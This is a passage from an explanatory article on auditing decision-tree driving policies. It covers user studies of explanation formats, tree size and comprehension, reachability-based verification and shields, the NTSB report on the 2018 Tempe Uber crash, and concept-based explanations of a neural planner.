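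The researchers made about 30% of the suggestions point away from the best route and justified these with an irrelevant feature, as in "turn left because the radio is set to NPR". They told participants beforehand that if a reason involved the weather, the radio or the sky, the assistant was malfunctioning and they should do the opposite.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Less with sentences than with feature maps (p = 0.002) |
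| Time to decide | Longer with trees than with either other form (p < 0.001) |
| Consecutive mistakes | Fewer with trees than with sentences (p = 0.001) or feature maps (p < 0.001) |
| Preference | Sentences first, feature maps second, trees last (p < 0.001 for each pair) |

The researchers think trees made it easier for people to see why their last decision was wrong, but the extra time people spent on the trees could also explain the result. Participants did not reliably perform best with their favourite form.

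A follow-up with 60 people tested ways of choosing the form of explanation for each person. In a comparison involving 12 people, participants accepted more wrong advice when the program chose based only on what they liked than when it also used their mistakes (p = 0.02). The researchers had also increased the number of possible sentences from 6 to 47 to make the explanations more varied, because some participants in the first study had memorised the correct ones.

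This tests fault-finding only in a narrow sense. Participants had to notice a word such as "weather", and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand instead of extracting them from a driving policy. The faults in the example tree have no such marker. Leaf 3 uses sensible features and thresholds, but it is dangerous because it lacks a lower limit. Some participants also recognised a wrong suggestion and followed it anyway because it pointed towards the goal, so accepting bad advice didn't always mean missing the error.

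An auditor most needs to be able to find faults in the driving rules, but none of these driving studies asked people to do that. All three main studies also share an author, Matthew Gombolay of Georgia Tech, and no independent group has repeated them yet.

### Tree size and the question asked

Evidence on tree size comes from outside driving. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions to 69 people to study which properties make a tree hard to use. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf a person needed for the answer. The number of leaves, which many algorithms try to minimise, is a poor guide to how hard a tree is to use, according to *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, another paper from the same team.

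The same tree can therefore make one question easy and another hard. In the example tree, explaining state A takes two tests, but listing every condition for KEEP SPEED means finding leaves 3 and 5, and leaf 3 is three tests down. Even in the depth-34 tree that a language model wrote for dense highway traffic, a question about a shallow leaf might be easy.

Piltaver and colleagues also propose a weighted sum of leaf depths as a measure of difficulty. If each leaf is weighted by its share of the logged states, the example tree scores 2.3, which is the average number of tests per decision. Leaf 4 contributes 0.1 to that score because it handles 5% of the states. This weighting suits someone who explains ordinary decisions, but an auditor also has to understand the leaves that are rarely reached.

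Even small trees can put people off. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to the public, showed people a tree with two features and two layers. Several thought it was unnecessary on the first screen, and one compared it to a program. Another wanted to see only their own position on the branch, to follow the features of their house. Highlighting one path may be enough for a passenger or a witness.

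A tree can also be too small to be informative. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for classifying mushrooms. One tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, while the other has an average path of 6.1 tests and shows which combinations of features lead to each answer. The researchers judged the larger tree more informative without testing either tree on people, but the example tree supports their view, since it never brakes when pruned to one split.

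Memory also limits how well people can use a tree. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), a study of database summaries, people classified items well when they could see a decision tree's rules, but their accuracy dropped significantly when they worked from memory. Of the 16 participants, 14 preferred the researchers' summaries to the tree. An auditor should keep the tree in view rather than rely on memory.

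Developers may eventually be able to choose a tree partly by how well people are likely to understand it. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a model, built from experiments on cancer screening, that predicts comprehension from a tree's characteristics. When the model was tested on data about Crohn's disease, people's understanding and accuracy improved. Driving would need its own experiments because its readers and features differ from those in medicine.

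### Measuring interpretability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose measuring the policy instead. They rewrite each policy as a plain Python program that runs every operation in sequence, a step they call unfolding. They then measure how long the program takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and how many bytes it occupies, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

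Unfolding is necessary because ordinary software masks differences between policies. Without unfolding, policies of the same type had nearly the same measurements even when one had far more parameters than another.

The researchers trained about 40,000 policies for simple control tasks, simulated robots and video games. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by decision time. When measured by program size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree contains many branches that a single decision never uses. Program size should matter more to an auditor who reads every leaf, and decision time to someone investigating a single incident.

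Kohler and colleagues consider the method valid partly because its results agree with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier than equations. Agreement on such a broad comparison doesn't show that the method can rank two trees for a particular reader. The measurements also don't account for what the features mean, so "gap ahead" and an obscure combination of sensor readings could take the same time to test.

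The measurements can even discourage a good repair. Adding the test above split 3 for a gap under 15 m removes a collision risk that many readers would have missed, but it also makes the example tree larger and some decisions slower, so the tree becomes less interpretable by both measures. Time and size are useful for narrowing down thousands of candidate trees, but they can't replace testing whether the people who will do the audit understand the tree.

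### A test for the audit team

A team can test itself in about half an hour. One member prepares the questions and doesn't take part. The others work separately, with the tree in view and a calculator. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) offers two useful rules for such a test: anyone stuck for about two minutes should skip the question, and the answers should depend only on the tree's structure, not on what the reader knows about the subject. Otherwise, an experienced driver may give the sensible action instead of the tree's.

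The test starts with predictions. For the original example tree, these four states each invite a different mistake:

| Gap ahead | Closing speed | Left-lane gap | Correct action | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 7 m/s | 40 m | KEEP SPEED | Using the 5 m/s threshold for a long gap |
| 30 m | 8 m/s | 10 m | KEEP SPEED | Putting a value on the wrong side of its threshold |
| 12 m | 4 m/s | 26 m | CHANGE LEFT | Expecting any short gap to cause braking |
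| 60 m | 9 m/s | 5 m | BRAKE | Assuming that a long gap rules out braking |

Readers write down an action, the time they took and their confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1. Someone who guesses among the three actions has a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four answers right. When readers can see the tree, the team should expect no errors and should find the cause of any that occur.

The confidence ratings show which errors are dangerous. Tambwekar and Gombolay add the confidence for correct answers and subtract it for wrong ones, so the maximum score on four questions is 4. A reader with three correct answers at 0.8 and one wrong answer at 1.0 scores 1.4. A reader whose confidence in the wrong answer is only 0.2 scores 2.2, and would probably have asked a colleague.

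The second part tests whether readers can find a planted fault. Each reader receives two trees in random order and isn't told how many are faulty. One is the repaired example tree, with the 15 m test above split 3. The other is the same tree with the threshold of split 4 raised from 8 to 18 m/s. The requirement is that the car brakes whenever avoiding a collision takes a deceleration of more than 2 m/s².

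The repaired tree meets this requirement. The altered tree fails at leaf 5. For example, with a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, the car needs to slow at 3.75 m/s² but keeps its speed. Readers who reject a tree must give a state where it fails, since guessing "pass" or "fail" would be right half the time. Rejecting the repaired tree also counts as an error, because false alarms lead to unnecessary edits.

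For a real driving tree, the person preparing the test should include the deepest leaves and those with the fewest logged states, and plant several kinds of fault, such as a reversed condition or a missing limit. If readers miss one kind of fault, the team should have a solver check every leaf for it and ask the readers to check the formula that states the requirement instead.

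## Checking what the tree does over a whole drive

An auditor can predict every decision correctly and still miss a crash that builds up over several of them. In state C (29 m, 5 m/s, 10 m), the original example tree chooses KEEP SPEED at leaf 3. Braking at only 0.4 m/s² would still avoid a collision, so this decision looks harmless on its own. But if the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the left lane stays full, the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and the car hits the vehicle ahead after 5.8 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the tree has by then chosen leaf 3 at 58 decisions in a row. The deceleration needed to avoid a collision passes 2 m/s² only when the gap falls below 6.25 m, 1.25 seconds before the impact.

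A correct decision to brake can also end in a crash, and an investigator who traced only that decision would find nothing wrong with it. For example, if the car starts in state A with a full left lane (20 m, 9 m/s, 10 m) and BRAKE reduces the closing speed by 4 m/s every second, one second of braking at leaf 1 brings the closing speed down to 5 m/s and the gap to 13 m. That state leads to leaf 3, so the car stops braking and collides 2.6 seconds later.

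### Following a whole box of situations

Simulating state C shows what happens from one starting point. Reachability analysis covers every starting point in a range at once, by computing the reachable set, which contains all the situations the car can get into from there. For a tree, it works as follows:

1. Start with a box of situations, given by a range for each feature.
2. Cut the box along the tree's splits, so that each piece lies within one leaf.
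3. Apply that leaf's action to the whole piece and compute where it can be one step later.
4. Check whether any piece contains a forbidden situation, such as a gap of zero. If not, go back to step 2 with the new pieces.

Let $R_j$ be the region of leaf $j$, $a_j$ its action, and $f(s,a)$ the situation one step after action $a$ in situation $s$. The set $S_i$ of situations at step $i$ then leads to

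$$S_{i+1} = \bigcup_j \{\, f(s, a_j) \mid s \in S_i \cap R_j \,\}.$$

The check starts with a box of gaps from 25 to 29 m, closing speeds from 3 to 5 m/s and left-lane gaps from 0 to 20 m. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the car makes one decision a second, the vehicle ahead holds its speed, and the left-lane gap doesn't change. The whole box lies in leaf 3, so it doesn't need to be cut. The smallest gap shrinks by 5 m per step and the largest by 3 m.

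| Time | Gap with the original tree | Gap with leaf 3 edited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 to 29 m | 25 to 29 m |
| 1 s | 20 to 26 m | 20 to 26 m |
| 2 s | 15 to 23 m | 15 to 23 m |
| 3 s | 10 to 20 m | 10 to 20 m |
| 4 s | 5 to 17 m | 7 to 17 m |
| 5 s | 0 to 14 m | 7 to 17 m |

With the original tree, the gap can reach zero at step 5. This is a real collision, because a car that starts 25 m behind and closes at 5 m/s covers that distance in five seconds.

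The last column uses the repaired leaf 3, which brakes at gaps under 15 m. Nothing changes until step 3, when the range of 10 to 20 m includes the new threshold. The analysis splits the range into a piece that brakes and a piece that keeps its speed, then splits the second piece again at step 4. The worst case is a gap of exactly 15 m at a decision. The car keeps its speed for one more second, starts braking at 10 m and needs 3.1 m to stop closing the gap, so the smallest gap is about 6.9 m.

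By step 7, the car is slower than the vehicle ahead in every piece. Neither BRAKE nor KEEP SPEED can make it close in again, so the result holds for any length of time under the same assumptions. The one-second steps make the repair look worse than it is. With ten decisions a second, the car starts braking by 14.5 m and the smallest gap is about 11.4 m.

The same calculation shows that the repaired tree also brakes for too long. It keeps braking until the gap is back to 15 m, even after the vehicle ahead has begun to pull away. In the worst case above, the car brakes for four seconds and loses 16 m/s. From 25 m/s, it would slow to 9 m/s on a highway, and the tree has no action for speeding up. Even at ten decisions a second, the car loses about 10 m/s. The tree would pass a check for collisions alone, so the auditor also needs a requirement that the car not drive much more slowly than the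 surrounding traffic.

### From ten steps to unlimited time

Researchers developed these checks on small control tasks. The most common task is CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Its four features are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues wrote the whole run as one logical formula and had a solver search for a run in which the pole falls. In 1.5 seconds, the solver proved that the pole never falls in the first ten steps. A step in the standard task lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers a fifth of a second. It also relies on a linear approximation of the cart's motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

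Their proof for a toy version of Pong goes much further, because it covers a game of any length. It shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, and each return is a new start of the same kind. At first the proof failed. The 31-node distilled tree had scored perfectly in testing, but the solver found the starting position from which it misses the ball. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that part of the game, ran the solver again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

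Writing a whole run as one formula soon becomes impractical, because the formula needs a copy of the policy for every step. Chang and colleagues tried this on CartPole with networks and their exact tree equivalents, and could not solve any case beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). They then computed the reachable set one step at a time, replacing it with an enclosing box before each new step. This let them check 25 steps of CartPole and 200 steps of a simpler task.

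Checking the tree only at its decision points can miss what happens between them. In the worst case for the repaired tree, the gap at successive decision points is 10 m, 7 m and 8 m, but it falls to 6.875 m a quarter of a second after the 7 m reading. A check at the decision points would therefore miss that the car had broken a requirement to stay at least 7 m away.

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues closed this loophole in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023) with a method that covers every moment between decisions. Their hardest example is a simulated quadrotor drone that must stay inside a corridor, controlled by a tree with 177 nodes that chooses among eight actions. They verified the tree for 30 decisions in under seven minutes on a laptop. The tree imitates a neural network that other researchers had verified earlier. Those researchers had to divide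 the starting situations into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

For CartPole, they found that after some time the reachable set contained only situations it had contained before. No new situations can arise from then on, so their five-node tree balances the pole forever, at least in the mathematical model. But the researchers also proved that no algorithm can answer the unlimited-time question for every tree, even if the motion depends only on the chosen action. They tried and failed to verify the harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts out hanging down.

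Other work extends verification to policies in which many trees contribute to each decision. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) groups similar situations into abstract states and uses a solver built for tree ensembles to find which states can follow one another. The abstract states include situations the policy cannot reach, so a state that looks dangerous may pose no real danger.

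### High scores and hidden failures

König and colleagues used VESPA to examine trees that seemed to have mastered CartPole. They distilled 21 trees with VIPER, trained 32 directly with SYMPOL and picked three high-scoring trees from each group. Each of the six averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 runs. A run earns one point per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track, so the score measures the same behaviour that the safety requirement covers.

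All six trees pass the ten-step check from 2018, but none could be verified for 200 steps, which is four seconds. VESPA verified one of them for only 27 steps.

A tree that VESPA fails to verify may still be safe, since VESPA sometimes raises false alarms or runs out of memory. But for two of the six, the researchers found actual runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting situations. At that rate, 1,000 test runs have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure, and a tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Of all 21 VIPER trees, including low-scoring ones, 20 had failures that sampling could find.

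### Retraining on the failures

VESPA also uses the failures it finds to repair the tree. It works backwards from a failure through the recorded actions to a set of situations that led to it. In CartPole it goes back ten steps, because at the moment of failure the pole is already falling and training from there would be pointless. VESPA then retrains the tree, starting half of the practice runs in those earlier situations and the other half normally, so that the tree can still handle ordinary situations. In CartPole, it keeps a new tree only if it can verify that tree for at least as many steps as the old one.

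The other benchmark was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. It must reach the top within 200 steps. The researchers divided the possible starting positions into 16,384 intervals and checked each one. To see whether the counterexamples helped, they also ran the same procedure using only normal starting situations.

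| Measure | Before | Retrained with counterexamples | Retrained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, average score | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar, starting intervals verified | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar, runs ending in a fully verified tree | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

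In CartPole, counterexamples mainly saved time, with two rounds achieving as much as ten rounds without them. No tree passed all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 retraining runs stopped because the verifier ran out of memory, so the true gains may be larger. The lower score is a drawback. The researchers think it fell because practice runs ended at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps. If so, the trees got better at the steps being verified but worse at the later ones.

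The MountainCar results are better, but further training of any kind produced most of the improvement. Counterexamples raised the number of successes from 46 to 53.

Neither benchmark is a driving task. MountainCar's only features are the car's position and speed, and there is no other traffic. The results support retraining on counterexamples, but they don't show that it would work for a highway policy.

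### Simulated drives on Interstate 94

The available evidence on how trees drive whole trips comes from simulation. Paleja and colleagues used the traffic simulator SUMO to train ICCTs to drive the stretch of Interstate 94 from their user study. The car joins at the first ramp and has to leave at the last, and the tree controls its acceleration and steering. The tree's 19 input features describe the car's position, lane and speed, and the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each of four lanes.

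The table shows the total events across ten test runs for each policy. The researchers varied how many features the formula in each leaf could use.

| Policy | Average score | Counted as collisions | Hard braking | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 leaves, one feature per formula | 878.72 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 leaves, two features | 899.65 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 leaves, one feature | 858.62 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
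| 4 leaves, two features | 910.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 leaves, one feature | 871.80 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Small network | 907.11 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Medium network | 901.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest network | 897.13 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two four-leaf trees are the same size, but one made 30 unsafe lane changes and the other made none. Their scores differ by only 6%, even though the score includes a penalty for unsafe lane changes. The small network made 13 unsafe lane changes, but someone choosing a policy by score might consider it almost as good as the best tree because it scored 907.11.

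The zeros should be interpreted cautiously. SUMO prevents collisions by braking the car as hard as necessary, so the researchers counted any deceleration above 10 m/s² as a collision and anything from 5 to 10 m/s² as hard braking. An unsafe lane change is an attempt to move into too small a space or into a lane that doesn't exist. The better four-leaf tree made no such attempt in ten runs, but at 95% confidence, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as about a quarter.

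Paleja and colleagues conclude that ICCTs can be safe controllers that follow traffic regulations. In their tests, a very small tree completed this trip ten times without any of the counted events. That doesn't show how often it would fail over thousands of trips, and the paper's robustness check covers only single decisions. Nobody has published a proof about whole drives for these trees.

### What the proof assumes

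A proof about whole drives depends on the equations that describe how the situation changes. The repaired example tree keeps a gap of at least 6.9 m if the vehicle ahead holds its speed. But if both vehicles start braking at 4 m/s² when the gap is 10 m, the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and the car hits the vehicle ahead two seconds later. To cover this case, the analysis has to allow for a range of behaviour by the other driver, which makes the reachable set larger at every step.

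Bastani and colleagues met this limit with the original Atari version of Pong. They had no equations for the game, so they could check only the robustness of single decisions. On a road, the equations would have to include brakes, tyres, measurement errors and other people. Testing the real software with a good simulator doesn't require equations that a solver can handle.

The closest benchmark to the highway example comes from an annual comparison of verification tools. A neural network controls the acceleration of a car following another vehicle that suddenly brakes. The car must stay behind by at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 m at 30 m/s. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report that one tool took 3.1 seconds to verify that the car does this for five seconds, or 50 decisions. Such proofs are therefore feasible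 for driving when the situation is this simple, with one lane, one other vehicle, one known manoeuvre and a starting gap of at least 79 m.

A proof usually covers only a limited time as well. The proof in the example had no time limit because the car ends up falling back in every case, and the toy Pong proof had none because the game keeps returning to the same kind of situation. A motorway journey has few such regular patterns, because vehicles enter and leave. If an auditor verifies five seconds from a box of starting situations, the proof does not cover the sixth second, or a lorry cutting in 8 m ahead of the car.

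False alarms arise because the computed set is usually larger than the true one. In the first table, the box after one second contains gaps from 20 to 26 m and closing speeds from 3 to 5 m/s. It therefore includes a car 20 m away and closing at 3 m/s, which is impossible because the gap can't have fallen below 22 m at that speed. This didn't change the result in the example, but such impossible situations can fall on the other side of a split, receive a different action and lead to a crash that no real car could have. A tree that VESPA verifies is safe under the stated model, but if VESPA rejects a tree, the auditor still has to look for a real run that fails.

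How often this happens depends on the task. In a separate check on MountainCar, 98.6% of the intervals that VESPA could not verify contained a real failure. For CartPole, König and colleagues divided the box of starting situations behind each failure into 16 smaller boxes and checked each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the larger one had failed. Using smaller boxes therefore helps, but takes more computing. Unlike boxes, slanted shapes can preserve the relation between distance and speed, but a tree's splits don't cut them as neatly.

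The amount of computation is the hardest limitation to remove. Each step can cut every piece into as many parts as the tree has leaves, so a tree with $L$ leaves could produce up to $L^k$ pieces after $k$ steps. For five leaves and ten steps, that is almost ten million. Most trees produce far fewer, because a piece often lies entirely within one leaf, as in the first three steps of the example. Schilling and colleagues found that the computation needed in practice depends mainly on how often the reachable set straddles a split, rather than on the size of the tree.

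More features make the problem worse. CartPole has four features, and VESPA ran out of memory on a large graphics processor before reaching four seconds. The Interstate 94 policies have 19, so cutting each feature's range in half once, to reduce false alarms, would turn one starting box into 524,288.

### Scenario tests and shields

Scenario testing runs the policy through many simulated or recorded situations. It can include the perception software, a realistic model of the brakes and a road full of other vehicles. Any failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated car, not a false alarm caused by an enlarged set. But it covers only the situations that somebody tried, so the CartPole tree that failed from 12 starts in 100 million would pass almost any practical test programme.

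Simulation and reachability analysis work well together. Before attempting a proof, the tool that verified the car-following benchmark simulates random runs to look for an easy failure. An auditor could do the same with the example tree, and a few runs from leaf 3 would reveal the crash. If the simulations find nothing, the auditor can use reachability analysis to look for rarer failures in a simplified model, then run each counterexample in the detailed simulator. Simulations without a failure don't prove that a controller is safe. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew so large that the tool could not verify the controller.

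A shield, which replaces unsafe actions during the drive, only has to deal with the present situation, so nobody has to follow every possible drive in advance. For the original example tree, a simple shield could allow KEEP SPEED only if braking a second later would still avoid a collision. With a closing speed $c$, a gap $g$ and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the condition is

$$g - c > \frac{c^2}{8}.$$

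From state C, with one decision a second, the shield allows KEEP SPEED at gaps of 29, 24, 19, 14 and 9 m. At 4 m it makes the car brake instead, and the gap shrinks to 0.9 m before the car stops closing in. The shield prevents the crash, but the repaired tree keeps a gap of 6.9 m. The shield also relies on the same assumption as the proof, so if the vehicle ahead brakes during that last second, 0.9 m may not be enough.

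König and colleagues object that someone must still prove that the shield itself is safe, and that it must stay installed for as long as the policy drives. The objection is fair, but a shield with one formula is easier to check than a tree with hundreds of leaves. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis as a shield to keep a large language model's decisions safe in an automated vehicle.

According to *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), accurate reachability analysis works in simple driving scenarios but is too slow to run in a moving car in complex traffic. Faster versions overestimate the danger and make the car too cautious. An auditor should therefore check how often the shield intervenes during normal driving, as well as whether it prevents collisions.

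A shield also makes each decision harder to explain. In the last second before the near miss, the trace correctly ends at KEEP SPEED, but the shield overrides the tree and the car brakes. As with any filter after the tree, the log should record both the tree's action and the final action, along with the values that triggered the shield. If the shield repeatedly overrides the same leaf, the developer should repair that leaf.

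## Safety evidence that the tree cannot supply

A proof that the example car brakes in time relies on the measured gap and closing speed. If those measurements are wrong, the proof still holds for the tree, but the car may crash. The tree also cannot show whether it has the right features, whether its data came from roads like those the car will drive on, or whether its behaviour is acceptable, so an auditor needs other evidence for all of these.

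### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. Its driving system was not a decision-tree policy, but parts of it followed fixed rules. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, describes these rules and their effects second by second.

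The system labelled each object and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label, such as following their lane. If the label changed, the system ignored the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
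|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
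| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and gradual slowdown |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, yet it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Each of its predictions followed from its rules and the label it had assigned. If an investigator had asked why the car did not react 2.6 seconds before impact, an accurate answer would have been that the system had classified her as a newly detected, stationary bicycle outside the car's path.

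The early seconds mattered most because the car could still have stopped with much less braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, so steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, judging by the recorded speeds, it had about 22 m left and needed to brake at more than 8 m/s².

The system counted any situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² as an emergency. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

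The rules were therefore at fault as well as the labels. If the system had kept the earlier positions when a label changed, it could have detected that the pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane. Uber changed the system to do this after the crash. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as writing that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, according to the full report, the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

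The NTSB attributed the crash primarily to the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not to the labels or the rules. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak oversight of operators. Even a perfect explanation of the software would not have covered these causes.

### Wrong inputs to the example tree

The example tree could fail in the same way, and an investigator would find nothing wrong with its trace. In state A (20 m, 9 m/s, 40 m), the car brakes. Suppose the perception software relabels the vehicle ahead, discards its earlier positions and reports a closing speed of 0 until it has a new estimate. The tree then receives 20 m, 0 m/s and 40 m and reaches leaf 2, so the car changes lane. If the software misses the vehicle and reports a default gap of 100 m, the tree reaches leaf 5 and the car keeps its speed.

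The robustness check described earlier is little help here, because it is designed for small errors, and these are errors of 9 m/s and 80 m. But the auditor can work out how much error a proof allows. The repaired tree, with its 15 m test above split 3, brakes whenever the measured values call for a deceleration of more than 2 m/s². Suppose the measured gap is exact but the closing speed $c$ is too low. If the car isn't braking at a gap of 15 m, the measured closing speed is at most 5 m/s. The true one breaks the requirement if

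$$\frac{c^2}{2 \times 15} > 2, \quad \text{that is, if } c > 7.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

That leaves a margin of 2.7 m/s. At leaf 5, where the gap is at least 30 m and the measured closing speed is at most 8 m/s, the margin is 2.9 m/s. So the proof about the tree holds on the road only if the perception software never underestimates the closing speed by more than 2.7 m/s.

Testing this requires comparing the software's output with independent measurements, including those of objects that the software missed or had just relabelled. A reassuring figure, such as a typical error of 0.5 m/s, may come only from vehicles that the software tracked without interruption.

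### Features and data that are missing

The example tree does not take into account how fast a car is approaching from behind on the left when it chooses a lane change. Suppose the gap ahead is 20 m, the closing speed is 3 m/s, and the left-lane gap is 40 m, ending at a car 30 m behind. If that car is travelling at the same speed as the automated car, there is room to move over. If it is approaching at 15 m/s, it will arrive in two seconds unless it slows down, and its driver has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or more to avoid a collision.

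The tree receives the same three numbers in both cases, so no choice of thresholds can separate the cases. A solver can't find the fault either, because the query would need a speed that isn't a variable in the tree. The Interstate 94 trees did include this speed.

An auditor can look for a missing feature by comparing outcomes within a leaf. Suppose another driver had to brake hard in six of the 150 logged states at leaf 2. If the gaps and closing speeds in those six look like those in the other 144, the cause probably lies outside the tree's features. This method works only if the log records what happened to other drivers, and it can reveal only problems that have already occurred. The auditor should also list what a careful driver checks before each manoeuvre and compare that list with the tree's features.

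The tree also has no input for the road surface, so it brakes at the same point on ice as on dry asphalt. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s² in state A, the car needs 40.5 m to lose 9 m/s of closing speed, but it has only 20 m.

A developer can deal with ice by adding a feature or by keeping the car off it. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to drive its operational design domain. Uber restricted its tests around Tempe to mapped routes and speeds up to 45 mph. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed any lighting. The crash happened within these limits, on a dry, lit street at night.

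Staying within the limits of the design domain is not evidence of safety unless the data covers that domain. The auditor should divide the log by the conditions in the domain and count the states in each. If all 1,000 states in the example log came from dry days, even perfect agreement between the tree and skilled drivers would not show that they agree at night or in rain.

### Other modules and the choice of limits

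Uber's one-second delay also shows that risk can arise after a policy has chosen an action. If the same module delayed the example tree's braking in state A by one second, the gap would shrink from 20 m to 11 m and the necessary deceleration would rise from 2.0 to 3.7 m/s². Every trace during that second would end in BRAKE even though the car was not slowing down.

An auditor who only follows the tree's output to the brakes could also overlook a missing safety system. Volvo had built collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber turned both off whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

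The delay was also a value judgement, because Uber accepted a later response to real hazards in return for fewer violent reactions to false alarms. The example tree involves a similar choice at split 2. Lowering the 5 m/s threshold would make the car brake earlier but also more often, which annoys passengers and surprises the drivers behind. The threshold alone doesn't explain why one risk is preferable to the other. Labels can also hide such judgements, as they did in Rothman's autopilot tree.

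### When a neural network supplies the features

If a tree tests a gap or a closing speed, an auditor can check that value with an independent instrument. Some trees might instead test a neural network's output, such as whether the vehicle ahead has stopped. The trace would then be easy to read, showing that the car brakes because the vehicle ahead has stopped. But it would be exact only for the last step, after the network had done the harder part of determining whether the vehicle had stopped.

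*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at MIT and Motional, presents the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which puts readable concepts inside a neural planner without using a tree. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and converts its internal values into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must then use these concepts to choose a trajectory.

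According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million labelled examples, and the researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1%. CW-Net shows which concepts were active, but unlike a tree, it gives no thresholds or tests that an auditor could follow from the concepts to the trajectory.

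The researchers tested CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver. The preprint and MIT describe tests on private ground, and Motional also reports tests on public roads around Las Vegas. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

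In another test, the planner had no features for cyclists and chose a trajectory that would have hit one, but a rule-based backup stopped the car every time. Because the car always stopped, the driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist, until the display suggested otherwise. Once the driver knew that the backup had stopped the car, he or she took more care near the cyclist.

In an online study, 120 people predicted what a car would do in situations recorded in Las Vegas, and they did significantly better with CW-Net's explanations. This is good evidence that readable concepts help people anticipate a neural planner, but not that the concepts are correct.

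The preprint's figures on that point are poor. Concept accuracy was 54%, and precision, the share of a concept's activations that match the labels, was 23%. For the cyclist concept, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found, was 0.00, so the concept never correctly identified a cyclist. MIT's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net "identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings" is hard to reconcile with these numbers, unless the version published in *Nature* in September 2026 improved on them.

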